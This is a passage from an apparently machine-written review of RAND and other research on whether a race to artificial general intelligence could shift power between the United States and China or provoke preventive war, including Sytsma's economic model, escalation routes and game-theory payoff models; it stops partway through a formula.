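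These findings suggest that a shift in power would be more gradual than sudden. Building thousands of drones and training officers to delegate take years, and deception and cyber resilience help a state withstand an attack. But the shift could still be difficult for the United States, whose armed forces rely heavily on small numbers of expensive weapons. Heitzenrater and colleagues warn that the country might have to change important parts of how it traditionally operates. A rival with good factories and adequate AI might gain more from large numbers of weapons than the country that invented the best model.

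### Eight futures

In *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025) consider what the world might be like after such a shift. They drafted a few scenarios from the existing literature, tested them in 26 interviews with AI researchers and geopolitical thinkers, including former policymakers, and revised them into a set of eight. They chose the scenarios for the size of their effects, not their likelihood, and they assume that AGI is possible and will transform the world.

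The scenarios differ in how centralised the development of AGI is and in who gains power. Centralisation depends on factors such as the cost of computing power, export controls on chips, and whether developers publish their models. Interviewees disliked reducing the question of who gains power to whether the United States wins or loses, so the scenarios use four outcomes instead.

| | United States gains | US adversaries gain | Both lose power | Development stops |
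|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several developers | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | Cold War 2 | The Wild Frontier | The Corked Bottle |
| One leading developer | The New '90s | Authoritarian Advantage | The AGI Coup | Mushroom Cloud Computing |

One state dominates in two of the eight scenarios. In *The New '90s*, AI favours attackers, which persuades Washington to take direct control of development and restrict its spread, and this gives the United States the lead. Other countries build AGI more than a year later and take years longer to put it to use. American AGI speeds up research in materials, biology and manufacturing, and the gains compound. The scenario depends on American companies having enough chips, security keeping thieves out, the AI doing what its makers intend, and the government managing the social disruption. Pavel and colleagues admit that historical analogies for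 this scenario are weaker than for some of the others.

In the scenario *Authoritarian Advantage*, China becomes dominant gradually and without a decisive weapon, mainly by adopting AI widely. It uses AGI throughout its economy and society, and sells surveillance systems and access to computing power in Latin America, Africa and the Middle East. The United States suffers unemployment, disinformation and unrest, and withdraws from world affairs. A loyal and truthful AGI might also help a dictator whose subordinates are afraid to report bad news, but only if he believed it and nobody had trained it to flatter him.

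Even *Cold War 2*, which the authors list among the outcomes that favour America's adversaries, ends in rough parity. China gains only in that the United States loses its former edge. When they discuss the coalition of democracies, the authors also say it is unclear whether leading in AI brings a lasting advantage, since a fast follower might get most of the benefits.

The interviews cannot show which future is likely. Most of the experts worked on AI, and the authors warn that the scenarios may reflect these experts' blind spots and interest in technical detail. The study is more useful for identifying the assumptions behind the scenarios. For one state to dominate, it must make an early breakthrough, keep rivals from copying it, and turn it into economic and military strength before they catch up.

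### The case for gradual change

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, RAND political scientist Michael Mazarr doubts that any state will get that far ahead. He expects superintelligence to emerge from "a thousand incremental steps" rather than a few large, obvious ones, and to be uneven. An AI might far exceed people at writing software but be only moderately useful in biology or strategy, where causes interact and chance plays a large part. Its discoveries would still have to be tested and its designs manufactured. If progress comes this way, there would be no single moment when one country could impose its will on everyone else.

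He adds that future systems will probably rely on several training methods and many kinds of linked chips, so different countries could be ahead in different areas. He worries more about the accumulating dangers of terrorists using AI to make a pathogen, attacks on infrastructure, and AI systems that cause harm on their own. Bombing another country's data centres would do little about most of these, and his proposed strategy relies instead on restraint and resilience.

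Uneven progress across fields is less reassuring than Mazarr suggests. A state could lag in biology and manufacturing and still gain a frightening lead in one area that matters to its rival, such as finding submarines or breaking into networks. His conclusion holds only if the obstacles to a decisive weapon are as serious where AI advances fastest as they are elsewhere.

RAND's Matan Chorev and Salman Ahmed reach a similar conclusion after mapping the capabilities a state needs to turn AI into national power. Chorev said in an interview with RAND that the United States and China will find it harder than they hope to convert a lead in AI into geopolitical dominance, because both will still depend on other countries for resources, components and markets. For example, Pavel and colleagues note that the United States doesn't control the whole supply chain for advanced chips and could not deny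 them to an adversary without help from its allies.

Chorev expects emerging powers to fall further behind the United States and China because none has the full combination of chips, computing power, capital, talent and energy needed to build frontier AI. His argument implies limits on what Washington or Beijing could do to the whole world, but less clearly on what one could do to the other. A leader that still needed foreign chips might be far ahead of its main rival, especially if its allies supplied them.

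### How a small lead could grow

AI research is skilled intellectual work, so a sufficiently capable AI could do it. The first laboratory with such a system could use it to build a better one, and use that to build the next, while its rivals still relied mostly on people. This process is often called an intelligence explosion. The laboratory could also run as many copies of each system as its computers allowed, without the years of training that human researchers need. A laboratory only a few months ahead might then make progress that would take its rivals years.

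Progress in small steps would not prevent a sudden shift in power, because each step could come sooner than the one before. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, cites Daniel Kokotajlo's argument that a decisive advantage could arise even from gradual, continuous progress. Mazarr's thousand steps could therefore still produce a sudden shift if the leader took most of them in a short time. The balance of power depends on whether the gap between the two sides tends to close or widen.

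Sytsma, a RAND economist, built a model to find out when it would widen. It has a leader and a follower, and it tracks the gaps between them in the quality of their AI, how widely they deploy it, their hardware and, in some versions, their capital. In the simplest case hardware is plentiful, and two gaps drive the result. Writing T for the technology gap and D for the deployment gap, both measured in logarithms, and leaving out the initial head start, they change like this:

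Change in T = aT + bD

Change in D = cT + dD

If *a* and *d* are negative, each gap would shrink on its own as rivals copied the technology and learned to use it. But *b* and *c* widen the gaps, because wider use produces experience that improves the AI, and better AI encourages wider use. The lead grows if *b* times *c* is greater than *a* times *d*. Suppose *a* and *d* are both −0.2, so that their product is 0.04. The lead fades if *b* and *c* are each 0.1, since their product is 0.01, but grows if they are each 0.3, since their product is then 0.09. This economic feedback can turn a temporary lead into a lasting one without an intelligence explosion.

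An intelligence explosion makes *a* positive, so a larger technology gap grows faster. Sytsma allows *a* to reach 0.5. At that value the logarithm of the leader's advantage doubles about every 1.4 years, even if deployment adds nothing. A 10 percent lead would become 21 percent after 1.4 years and 46 percent after 2.8 years. After seven years the leader's technology would be about 21 times as good as the follower's.

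The estimate behind the value of 0.5 for *a* is rough. Sytsma starts from Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson's estimates that recent software improvements have been equivalent to doubling computing power about every six months, and that automating AI research could make this three to six times faster. He assumes a speed-up of four, that half of software progress affects the general quality of the technology, and that a quarter of the extra speed remains as a gap after rivals imitate the leader. He also assumes that only the leader has automated its research. Another problem is that a constant faster rate of software improvement would give the leader the same logarithmic gain each year, whereas a positive *a* makes the annual gain grow. The value of 0.5 is best treated as an extreme case for exploration.

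Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with randomly chosen values. In about a fifth of them, the gap eventually closed. In about half, the leader became at least 100 times richer than the follower within 20 years, which requires its economy to grow roughly 26 percentage points faster each year. Of those cases, 96 percent included self-accelerating research. In the remaining simulations, the gap was widening, but after 20 years the leader was on average only about 30 percent richer, which looks much more like ordinary competition between large economies.

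These shares are not probabilities, because they depend on the range of values Sytsma chose for *a*. He drew *a* evenly from between −0.3 and 0.5, so about five in eight simulations assumed self-accelerating research. A narrower range would have produced fewer runaway leads. He also assumes that AGI can fully replace human labour and that its owners can control it. His "decisive economic advantage" is an advantage in wealth, and he leaves open whether the leader could turn it into military or political dominance.

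### Measuring AI's contribution to AI research

Whether Mazarr's expectation or a runaway lead is more likely depends on how much AI speeds up AI research. The share of a laboratory's code that AI writes does not measure this, because researchers also have to choose questions, wait for experiments to run on scarce chips, and judge the results. If AI instantly did the work that used to take two-thirds of a project's time, and the rest took as long as before, the project would finish three times faster. For it to finish six times faster, AI would have to instantly do the work that used to take five-sixths of the time. A model might write nearly all the code without producing that speedup if coding had never been the slowest part.

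A better measure would be the pace of progress, such as how quickly developers reduce the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance. If this efficiency went from doubling every six months to doubling every month or two, and kept that pace, it would strongly support the case for a sudden shift. If the pace barely changed while AI took over more and more tasks, Mazarr's view would look stronger. A company's measurements of its own research also need outside checks, because the company chooses what counts as a contribution and may benefit commercially from a high figure.

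Evidence that one state was pulling away from another would have to show that the leader had automated its research, that the follower had not, and that the follower could not soon copy or steal the method. Measurements from a single company provide little evidence about the last two conditions. Even a proven speed-up would not be enough, because if American and Chinese laboratories both became four times faster, neither would gain on the other in Sytsma's terms.

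The time needed to build hardware also slows the process. According to Sytsma's sources, a chip factory takes 2.5 to 6.5 years to build, and a data centre takes 1.25 to 5.5 years. An AI could improve its software much sooner than its owner could build either. The leader might therefore advance quickly with the hardware it already had, then slow down when it needed more.

### Why speed matters for war

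A state that expects to fall 2 percent further behind its rival each year loses little by waiting a year, and it can use the time to copy what works, look for allies, and find out whether the forecast was right. If it expects to be helpless in a year, it could lose everything by waiting. The gradual decline might eventually add up to just as large a loss, but the state would never face a last chance to act.

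Sytsma's simulations show how such a window could close. He tested the effect of the follower intervening once the leader was five times richer. The more effective package combined tight controls on advanced computing with limits on the leader's supply chains and construction. At medium strength, it prevented a hundredfold gap in 68 percent of the runaway cases without self-accelerating research, but in only 6 percent of those with it. The strongest version prevented the gap in 12 percent of the cases with self-accelerating research, or about 25 percent if the follower acted earlier.

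A state that was behind in the race and believed these results would have reason to act before it knew whether it had lost. Sytsma models only economic measures, but a government considering sabotage or bombing would face the same time pressure. It might also lack the peaceful option of cutting the leader off from chips, because a state that is behind may not control the chip supply.

*Mushroom Cloud Computing*, by Pavel and colleagues, describes China under this pressure. China fears that America's lead in AI and restrictions on Chinese access to chips will leave it permanently weaker, and it may threaten military action to take Taiwan. Despite the title, the scenario does not describe a nuclear attack. Pavel and colleagues write that China's nuclear weapons might restrain it, but that such restraints could fail if its leaders thought AGI would decide the country's long-term power. Like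 Mitre, they stress that a mistaken belief about AGI could be enough to drive the conflict.

Mazarr accepts this point. When he wrote, most reports suggested that Chinese experts saw the competition as gradual and did not expect a sudden strategic defeat, while American officials assumed they were ahead and could stay ahead. He thinks leaders on both sides will become calmer as they see that progress is slow and uneven, although one sharp threshold could change their minds. He may be overestimating how much each side can see of the other's laboratories. In one set of RAND's crisis exercises, Predd and colleagues found that players who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive American response that would have bypassed the government's usual procedures.

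## Why a state falling behind might use force

In his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, RAND political scientist Karl Mueller sets out two conditions that must be met before the AI race leads to war. First, the race must give leaders a motive to use force, such as insecurity, hatred or a belief that nobody can beat them. Second, deterrence must fail, meaning that they decide attacking is better than holding back. Mueller focuses on that decision because most discussions of AI and war concentrate on the motive. He finds some comfort in history, since states have always had enemies but have seldom gone to war with each other, particularly in the past 80 years.

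Mueller considers preventive attack the most relevant route to war over AGI. In this scenario, a state sees signs that its rival is pulling ahead and believes that whoever reaches AGI first will keep a large advantage. It fears permanent inferiority, chooses force over its other options, and starts a conflict that escalates. Each step depends on a judgement that could be wrong.

### From signs of progress to fear

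A government cannot count a rival's AI systems as it once counted missiles. Sarah Kreps writes in her chapter that the important progress is in datasets, private code and closed computing clusters, and that commercial developers do much of the leading work. Outsiders can see published test results, the scale of computing and the energy it consumes, but a huge new data centre might be training a system far ahead of anything public or simply answering customers' questions. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who also contributed a chapter, doubts that outsiders will be able to tell from external signals alone whether computing power serves civilian or military purposes.

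Public statements do little to correct mistaken beliefs about AGI. Mueller notes that companies and individuals have strong incentives to exaggerate what AGI will do, because high expectations attract investment, and that the US government has a relatively small voice in the discussion. Officials in Beijing may read a Californian company's statements to investors as a warning.

Signs of progress are frightening only to a state that thinks coming second is dangerous. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, trace the risks of an all-out race to the expectation that the winner will enjoy an overwhelming and enduring advantage. In a RAND paper of July 2025, *Heeding the Risks of Geopolitical Instability in a Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Mueller had sorted the powers that AGI's advocates promise into four kinds:

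- military and cyber weapons against which other states cannot protect themselves
- defences that make their owner invulnerable, particularly to a large nuclear strike
- explosive economic growth that changes the international distribution of power
- control of information good enough to manipulate a rival's political system

He calls these capabilities hypothetical. A rival's leaders would need to believe in only one of them to be afraid, but they would also have to believe that it would arrive before they could respond and that they could not soon get it themselves. If they expected to catch up within two years, they might endure even a large disadvantage.

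American and Chinese leaders would interpret the evidence with suspicion. Chase and Marcellino (2025), in RAND's *Incentives for U.S.-China Conflict, Competition, and Cooperation*, report that American policymakers regard China as the main challenge to national security and increasingly worry that it will take Taiwan by force or coercion. Some American analysts also think China wants to displace the United States in the Indo-Pacific and eventually eclipse its influence worldwide. Chinese analysts believe that the United States wants to undermine the Communist Party and slow China's economic and scientific progress. Xi Jinping has publicly accused America and its partners of "containment, suppression, and encirclement", and in a May 2025 white paper China complained of stronger American alliances and intermediate-range missiles in the region. Chinese leaders who already believe this could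 easily see an American lead in AGI as a way to complete the encirclement.

Chase and Marcellino find that only one of the five problems Mitre and Predd list, the wonder weapon, creates an incentive for conflict. They classify the other four as reasons for cooperation, or for a mixture of cooperation and competition. This fits the argument that a sudden loss of power is more dangerous than a gradual one. But a government watching its rival improve could mistake the start of its own slow decline for the approach of a decisive weapon. The classification also fits poorly with Mitre's account of instability, in which the race itself may cause a conflict.

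Leaders who fear lasting inferiority may start a war they expect to go badly because they expect peace to be worse. Mueller calls this strategic desperation and gives the example of Japan's attack on the United States in 1941. He finds it plausible that Chinese leaders would feel the same if they faced a decisive loss in the race to AGI.

The two states could in principle avoid war through a bargain in which the leader promises to share the benefits of AGI and leave its rival alone, and the rival agrees not to attack. But the leader would be making its promise before it became much stronger, and nobody could force it to keep its word afterwards. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, and many regard it as a central cause of preventive war. Mueller recognises the problem when he warns that governments can abandon peace agreements and that benign intentions can turn malignant.

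### The choice of response

A state that has fallen behind can respond without force. Mueller suggests that China might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first, expecting to copy the technology and put it to better use. China would then give priority to spying, and an attack would be counterproductive because it would damage the research China hoped to exploit. Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private American laboratory. A state that can steal a model has less reason to use force, and Brundage's chapter cites RAND experts who found that the leading AI companies were years away from reliably keeping out sophisticated state attackers.

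Mueller lists the possible targets of an attack as laboratories, chip factories, data centres, power supplies, the models themselves, and people ranging from researchers to investors. The possible methods include hacking, hidden sabotage, assassination, coercive threats, open sabotage with explosives, and long-range missiles. Governments have used or considered nearly all of these methods to stop other states from building nuclear weapons.

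These methods differ in how extreme they are and how easily the victim can identify the attacker. Nobody could bomb American AI facilities anonymously, because American sensors would detect the attack and very few states could carry it out. A faulty component or a corrupted training run would be much harder to trace, but Mueller expects that attacks small enough to hide would have limited effects. The United States has a large and varied AI industry, and he thinks crippling it with physical attacks would take more than "a few low-casualty pinpricks".

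Small attacks may still appeal to a state that wants more time. A few months' delay would matter little in a race lasting decades, but could seem vital to leaders who expected their rival to reach AGI within the year. Mueller adds that when an attack costs almost nothing, even a tiny chance of success can make it worth trying. In the RAND exercise that Predd and colleagues describe, players' advice depended on how much time they thought they had, which depended on what they meant by AGI.

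The state in front might also use force. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, examine three ways pressure for a preventive war might build up. They conclude that such a war is unlikely, but more likely as an attempt to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. They reach the same conclusions in a revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*.

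One possible reason is that a laggard would have to attack on the basis of a forecast about a technology nobody has yet built, while a state that already has AGI has seen what it can do, knows what it would lose if a rival caught up, and may think its new weapons make an attack less risky. According to *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, a page that summarises Mueller's July 2025 paper, the paper covers how a state would respond both to the prospect of losing the race and to challenges to its newly won dominance.

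Burdette and Demelash base their judgement of "low" on a framework and scenarios, and neither abstract gives a number for it. The judgement also depends on what leaders believe. The newsletter Import AI uses their work to illustrate a dilemma for people who advise governments. Telling leaders how powerful AI could become helps them prepare, but it may also give them a reason to attack. Not telling them avoids that danger but leaves them uninformed.

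### When an attack looks worthwhile

A simple calculation shows how much can depend on belief. It is this reference's own illustration and does not come from RAND. Suppose that a leader regards an attack as worthwhile if

p × q × L > C

Suppose p is the leader's estimate of the chance that the rival will come to dominate without a strike, and q is the chance that a strike would prevent it. L is the loss from being dominated, and C is the expected loss from the war. The state attacks if pqL is greater than C. If q is 0.5, L is 100 and C is 22, the state waits when the leader puts p at 0.3, which makes pqL 15, but attacks when the leader puts p at 0.6, which makes pqL 30.

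The two cases differ only in the leader's belief. The rival's laboratories may be no further ahead, and the war would be no less damaging. The decision changes when p passes 0.44, so one alarming intelligence report could be enough to change it.

The choice changes if covert sabotage is an option. Suppose sabotage has only a 10 percent chance of preventing domination but an expected loss of just 2. The table shows each option's value after subtracting its expected loss, with waiting counted as zero.

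| Believed chance of domination | Open strike | Sabotage | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −17 | −1 | Wait |
| 0.3 | −7 | +1 | Sabotage |
| 0.6 | +8 | +4 | Open strike |

With these figures, the leader prefers sabotage to waiting once p rises above 0.2, and an open strike to sabotage once p rises above 0.5. A state could therefore start covert attacks well before it was frightened enough to go to war, and those attacks could lead to a war it had not chosen.

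A rival's nuclear weapons increase C. If the leader thinks an open strike has a 5 percent chance of leading to nuclear war, and counts that war as a loss of 1,000, C rises by 50, to 72. An open strike is then not worthwhile even if the leader is certain of being dominated, because q × L is only 50. But if the leader thinks domination would be five times as bad, with L at 500, the threshold for p falls to about 0.29. A leader who overestimates what AGI can do could therefore decide to strike despite fearing nuclear war. If Fearon is right that a nuclear-armed laggard can still resist coercion, the true loss from domination would probably be smaller.

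The calculation assumes that the leader must either strike now or lose the chance. If the leader can wait six months and still strike effectively, waiting has some value, because the leader may learn that the rival's project has stalled. The calculation also assumes that the leader will accept any gamble with a positive expected value, but Mueller thinks leaders usually avoid knowingly taking large risks when they go to war.

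### Whether a faster race would be safer

Brundage and Kreps disagree about what pace of progress would be most likely to cause an attack. Brundage expects very fast progress. In his chapter, published in September 2025, he predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. He thinks competition at this speed makes developers careless. AI companies used to hold some models back for many months, but their reports now typically describe external testing lasting a few days to a few weeks. He reads the policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind as having allowed each company to relax its safeguards if others did.

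One crisis that Brundage considers likely is what he calls a preemptive war, although by the usual definition it would mostly be preventive. A state fears that its rival is close to an intolerable capability, such as an unstoppable cyberweapon, and feels an overwhelming "imperative to strike first" despite incomplete information. He does not think the Cold War offers much reassurance, because the superpowers had years to develop the idea of mutually assured destruction, talk to each other's armed forces and agree on confidence-building measures, while AI could transform the strategic situation within weeks or months.

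His evidence for that speed comes from business, where a new model can change the ranking of companies almost overnight. Military power changes more slowly. Mueller assumes that armed forces and economies would need more than a few years to integrate AGI widely, which would give a state that had fallen behind time to respond. Brundage also expects other states to stay close behind the United States by default, partly because they can steal its technology, and a state that is only slightly behind has less to fear. These objections reduce the real danger of falling behind more than the perceived danger. Brundage says a state might strike because it believed the point of no return was near, whether or not it was.

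Kreps thinks full AGI is probably 15 to 30 years away and that the long wait is the greater danger. She draws on the security dilemma, as described by the political scientist Robert Jervis, in which a state that cannot tell whether its rival's new capability is defensive assumes the worst and builds up its own forces, which frightens the rival in turn. Eventually, striking early can seem safer than falling behind. Kreps believes such uncertainty led to the repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba between 1945 and 1962. In her view, faster progress that both sides could observe would shorten the period of confusion and give them more consistent expectations.

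Kreps's argument supports openness better than it supports speed. A slow race in which both sides published their test results and the scale of their training runs would also reduce confusion. A fast race gives the leader more reason to keep secrets, because a few months' lead is worth more. Kreps admits that a country that discloses its progress may lose out to one that doesn't, and that China might see an advantage in secrecy. She hopes tracking computing power and energy use would let states verify some activity without intrusive inspections.

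Clear information can also make a frightened state more likely to attack. If published results showed one country pulling far ahead, the laggard might have good reason to raise its estimate of p from 0.3 to 0.6, and better knowledge of the leader's facilities might convince it that a strike would work. A state that does not know whether it is losing, or what it would have to destroy, may be more willing to wait. More openness makes an attack less likely when the truth is reassuring or when the exposed facilities can survive an attack.

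In a RAND podcast (2026), Mueller says that Cold War fears of a surprise attack were common in the 1950s and eased by the later 1960s, when both superpowers could reliably retaliate after a nuclear attack and crises became less intense. On this account, knowing more about the enemy would not have helped much if each side had learned that its own bombers were easy to destroy.

Kreps also hopes that AGI itself will prevent misunderstandings. Governments and companies could build separate simulators with shared standards and use them to predict how a rival would react to sanctions or a blockade. She accepts that these systems could make errors, and that a chain of errors could drive escalation if leaders trusted the results too much. Mueller is more doubtful about the forecasts, since decisions to go to war involve many factors and there are few past cases to learn from. Even a good simulator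 would come too late for the ambiguous years before AGI, which worry Kreps most.

Brundage and Kreps are partly describing different futures. If Brundage is right about the dates, Kreps's long period of ambiguity will hardly occur. If Kreps is right, governments will have much longer to build safeguards and agree on rules than Brundage expects, but also longer to misjudge each other.

### From a first strike to a wider war

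Mueller explains why the victim of an attack may not accept the limited exchange the attacker might hope for, in which each side damages some of the other's computers. A state that is losing the race could willingly sacrifice part of its own AI industry to do similar damage to the leader's, and consider it a good trade, so retaliation in kind would not deter it. The leader would have to threaten something worse, and carrying out that threat would widen the conflict.

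The victim may also misunderstand the attack's purpose. If the damaged systems support its armed forces, it could reasonably suspect that the attacker is preparing for war. A state that sees an attack coming has reason to destroy the attacker's weapons first, which Mueller says could directly or indirectly cause a major war. Covert operations are also risky because a government that expects to remain hidden may not have planned for discovery.

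Mueller and Brundage disagree about whether a war could start without anyone deciding to start it. Mueller assumes it could not, and considers the historical evidence strong. Brundage worries about a "flash war", named after the 2010 stock market flash crash, in which automated systems react to each other's moves and cause serious harm before people understand what is happening. Mueller's evidence comes from conflicts in which people gave the orders, so it is less reassuring about forces that respond automatically. Brundage also worries about human operators who rely too heavily on AI's recommendations, so the danger he describes does not depend on giving machines the authority to attack.

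### Three routes to nuclear danger

One reason a state might use force is that its leaders expect their nuclear missiles and submarines to become useless and want to act while the weapons still work. Brundage imagines AI that could "instantly neutralize" a state's "nuclear deterrent". Chase and Marcellino give the example of a missile defence that cancels out an adversary's deterrent, and write that a country without a wonder weapon "might feel the necessity to strike first" against one about to obtain it. The collection's editors add that such a fear could lead to preventive action even if a disarming strike is "a technical fantasy".

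None of these passages specifies a nuclear first strike. The frightened state might attack data centres with conventional missiles or cyberattacks. Fearon comes closer to describing nuclear use when he worries about a crisis in which each side expects the other to attack. Mazarr thinks the danger from weapons that disarm other nations is "not so great". Mitre's testimony does not mention the loss of a nuclear deterrent. Kreps discusses nuclear weapons only as history and as a contrast with AI.

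A state that is behind could instead threaten to use nuclear weapons unless its rival stopped work on AGI. Mueller, Brundage, Kreps, Mitre and Mazarr do not describe such an ultimatum. Mueller includes "coercive threats" among the means of preventive attack but does not say whether they might be nuclear. He explicitly discusses nuclear weapons only as a defense, with American and Chinese arsenals discouraging large attacks on each country's own AI industry. Fearon also describes a defensive use, writing that a state could answer coercion with "nuclear risk or piecemeal nuclear use".

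Brundage suggests that, in extreme cases, a coalition might threaten "security actions" against a state that violated agreed AI safety standards, but he does not mention nuclear weapons. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), who do not write for RAND, propose a form of deterrence called mutual assured AI malfunction, which is based on preventive sabotage.

Mazarr writes that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland "short of the use of nuclear weapons". He offers this as a reason to doubt threats against AI projects. It could also mean that a government determined to stop its rival, and unable to do so by conventional means, would have only a nuclear threat left to try. The rival might well think the threat was a bluff, because carrying it out would invite the destruction of the attacker's own cities. But Mueller says of nuclear threats in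 general that people tend to take even a small chance of catastrophe seriously.

The remaining route to nuclear war is escalation from a conventional or cyber attack, which could happen without any leader planning it. Mueller gives the most specific account, writing that some attacks on AI would have "little or no potential to trigger a nuclear response", but that the point at which this stops being true is uncertain, possibly even to the victim's own leaders. An attacker trying to stay below that point could therefore cross it. In discussing an extension of the 2024 agreement between Washington and Beijing that humans should make decisions about using nuclear weapons, Chase and Marcellino raise the possibility that AI-enabled systems could cause "accidental or inadvertent escalation". Brundage describes the results of a flash war as devastating but does not say that they would be nuclear,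 and in the RAND podcast Mueller speaks more generally of avoiding "a ruinous war with the Chinese".

None of these authors estimates the probability of nuclear war over AGI by any of the three routes. Burdette and Demelash call the probability of war low, but they do not separate nuclear war from other kinds in their abstracts. Brundage considers disaster highly likely on the current path, but includes terrorism and loss of control over AI as well as war. Fearon says that even an AGI could not predict some things, such as whether a war between the United States and China would become nuclear.

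## What RAND's game theory models show

Game theory is the mathematics of decisions in which each side's best choice depends on the other's, such as a government's decision whether to race or attack a rival. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that choose how fast to develop AGI. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the United States and China as players that can cooperate with or sabotage each other, and later adds the possibility of preemptive strikes.

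### Reading a payoff matrix

A payoff matrix lists what each player gets from every combination of choices. A forum post, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, gives an example in which two countries choose whether to build nuclear weapons. Building them lowers a country's payoff by 1. A country that builds them alone can take 2 from its rival. If both build them, neither can take anything and each loses 1. The first number in each cell is Country 1's payoff and the second is Country 2's.

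| | Country 2 does not build | Country 2 builds |
|---|---|---|
| Country 1 does not build | 0, 0 | −2, 1 |
| Country 1 builds | 1, −2 | −1, −1 |

If Country 2 does not build, Country 1 gets 1 by building and 0 by holding back. If Country 2 builds, Country 1 loses 1 by building and 2 by holding back. Building is therefore a dominant strategy, meaning it is better whatever the other country does. Country 2 faces the same payoffs, so both build and get −1, although each would have got 0 if neither had built.

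That result is also a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can do better by changing only its own choice. A game is a prisoner's dilemma when dominant strategies lead both players to an outcome worse for both than cooperation. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher developed the game at RAND in 1950, and the mathematician Albert Tucker named it. In the usual story, the police question two suspects separately. Each does better by betraying the other, but if both betray, both do worse than if they had both stayed silent.

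The dilemma depends on the payoffs. If building lowered a country's payoff by 3, a country that built alone would get −1 instead of 0, and one that built in reply would get −3 instead of −2, so neither would build.

### Two countries choosing a speed

In the model by Abraham and colleagues, each country chooses between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. They choose once, at the same time, and exactly one of them is certain to develop AGI. Four quantities determine the payoffs:

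- A is the payoff to the country that develops AGI first, including what it gains from adopting the technology.
- B is the payoff to the other country, which adopts AGI later.
- x is the chance that a country at the baseline pace still gets there first when its rival accelerates. It is less than one half.
- c is a cost that both countries bear if either of them accelerates. It covers misuse, uncontrolled AI and instability between great powers.

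If both countries choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. Country 1's expected payoffs are as follows, and Country 2's are the mirror image.

| | Country 2: baseline | Country 2: accelerated |
|---|---|---|
| Country 1: baseline | 0.5A + 0.5B | xA + (1 − x)B − c |
| Country 1: accelerated | (1 − x)A + xB − c | 0.5A + 0.5B − c |

The paper leaves these quantities as letters. For illustration, let A be 100, B be 20, x be 0.25 and c be 10. A country that accelerates alone has a 75 percent chance of being first, so its expected payoff is 0.75 × 100 + 0.25 × 20 − 10 = 70. The full matrix is a prisoner's dilemma:

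| | Country 2: baseline | Country 2: accelerated |
|---|---|---|
| Country 1: baseline | 60, 60 | 30, 70 |
| Country 1: accelerated | 70, 30 | 50, 50 |

Accelerating gives 70 instead of 60 against a cautious rival, and 50 instead of 30 against a fast one. Both countries accelerate and get 50 each. In general, accelerating is the dominant strategy when

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

The left side is the expected benefit of better odds of being first. Here it is 0.25 × 80 = 20, and the risk is only 10. Mutual restraint becomes an equilibrium if c rises above 20. With c at 30, for example, a country that accelerates alone gets 50, which is less than the 60 it would get by holding back. With c left at 10, mutual restraint would also become an equilibrium if B rose above 60 or x rose above 0.375.

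Mutual acceleration also remains an equilibrium however large c is. Once one country accelerates, both incur c whatever the other does, so the other can improve its odds only by accelerating too. When c is 30, a country facing an accelerating rival gets a payoff of 30 if it also accelerates and 10 if it holds back. Abraham and colleagues call this a coordination game. Both countries prefer mutual restraint, but each will hold back only if it expects the other to do the same.

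The payoffs also show how confident a country has to be. It should hold back only if it thinks the chance that its rival will hold back is greater than

(0.5 − x)(A − B) ÷ c

With c at 30, this is 20 ÷ 30, or two-thirds. With c at 100, it is one-fifth. A greater shared danger reduces the trust needed for restraint, but some trust is always necessary. In this model, persuading both governments that AGI is dangerous would not stop a race if each still expected the other to race.

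Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each state. In RAND's model, this holds only if the risk exceeds the expected benefit of better odds and the state has good reason to expect restraint from its rival.

### Choosing again until AGI arrives

Governments revise their policies as they learn, so Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose repeatedly. Repetition can support cooperation because a country that cheats in one round may be punished in a later one. This threat fails if both countries know which round is the last. Neither can be punished for cheating in that round, so both will cheat. Neither then has a reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first.

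In the model, neither country knows which round of the race to AGI will be the last. After each round, the race continues with probability p. Otherwise, one country develops AGI and the game ends. Until then, both countries earn returns from ordinary progress in AI. In each round, a country earns C if both stay at baseline, D if both accelerate, and F if it accelerates alone.

In the simpler repeated version, each country picks one pace and keeps to it until AGI arrives. Mutual restraint is then an equilibrium if

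(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c < [p ÷ (1 − p)] × (C − F)

The fraction in square brackets is the expected number of rounds before AGI, not counting the round in which it arrives. When c is 10, the left side is 10. If careful development then earns 5 a round and accelerating alone earns 3, restraint is an equilibrium when p is greater than five-sixths, meaning AGI has less than a one-in-six chance of arriving in any round.

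In this version, a long wait helps only if caution yields a higher payoff in the meantime. If accelerating alone instead yields 6 a round and caution yields 5, then with p at 0.9, c must exceed 29 for restraint to be an equilibrium, compared with 20 in the one-shot game. This case seems at least as plausible, because a country whose companies release better products sooner would expect to earn more from them.

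The other repeated version lets countries react. Both start at baseline, and if either accelerates, both accelerate from then on. Game theorists call this strategy a grim trigger. Restraint holds if

c + [p ÷ (1 − p)] × (C − D) > (1 − p)(0.5 − x)(A − B) + p(F − D)

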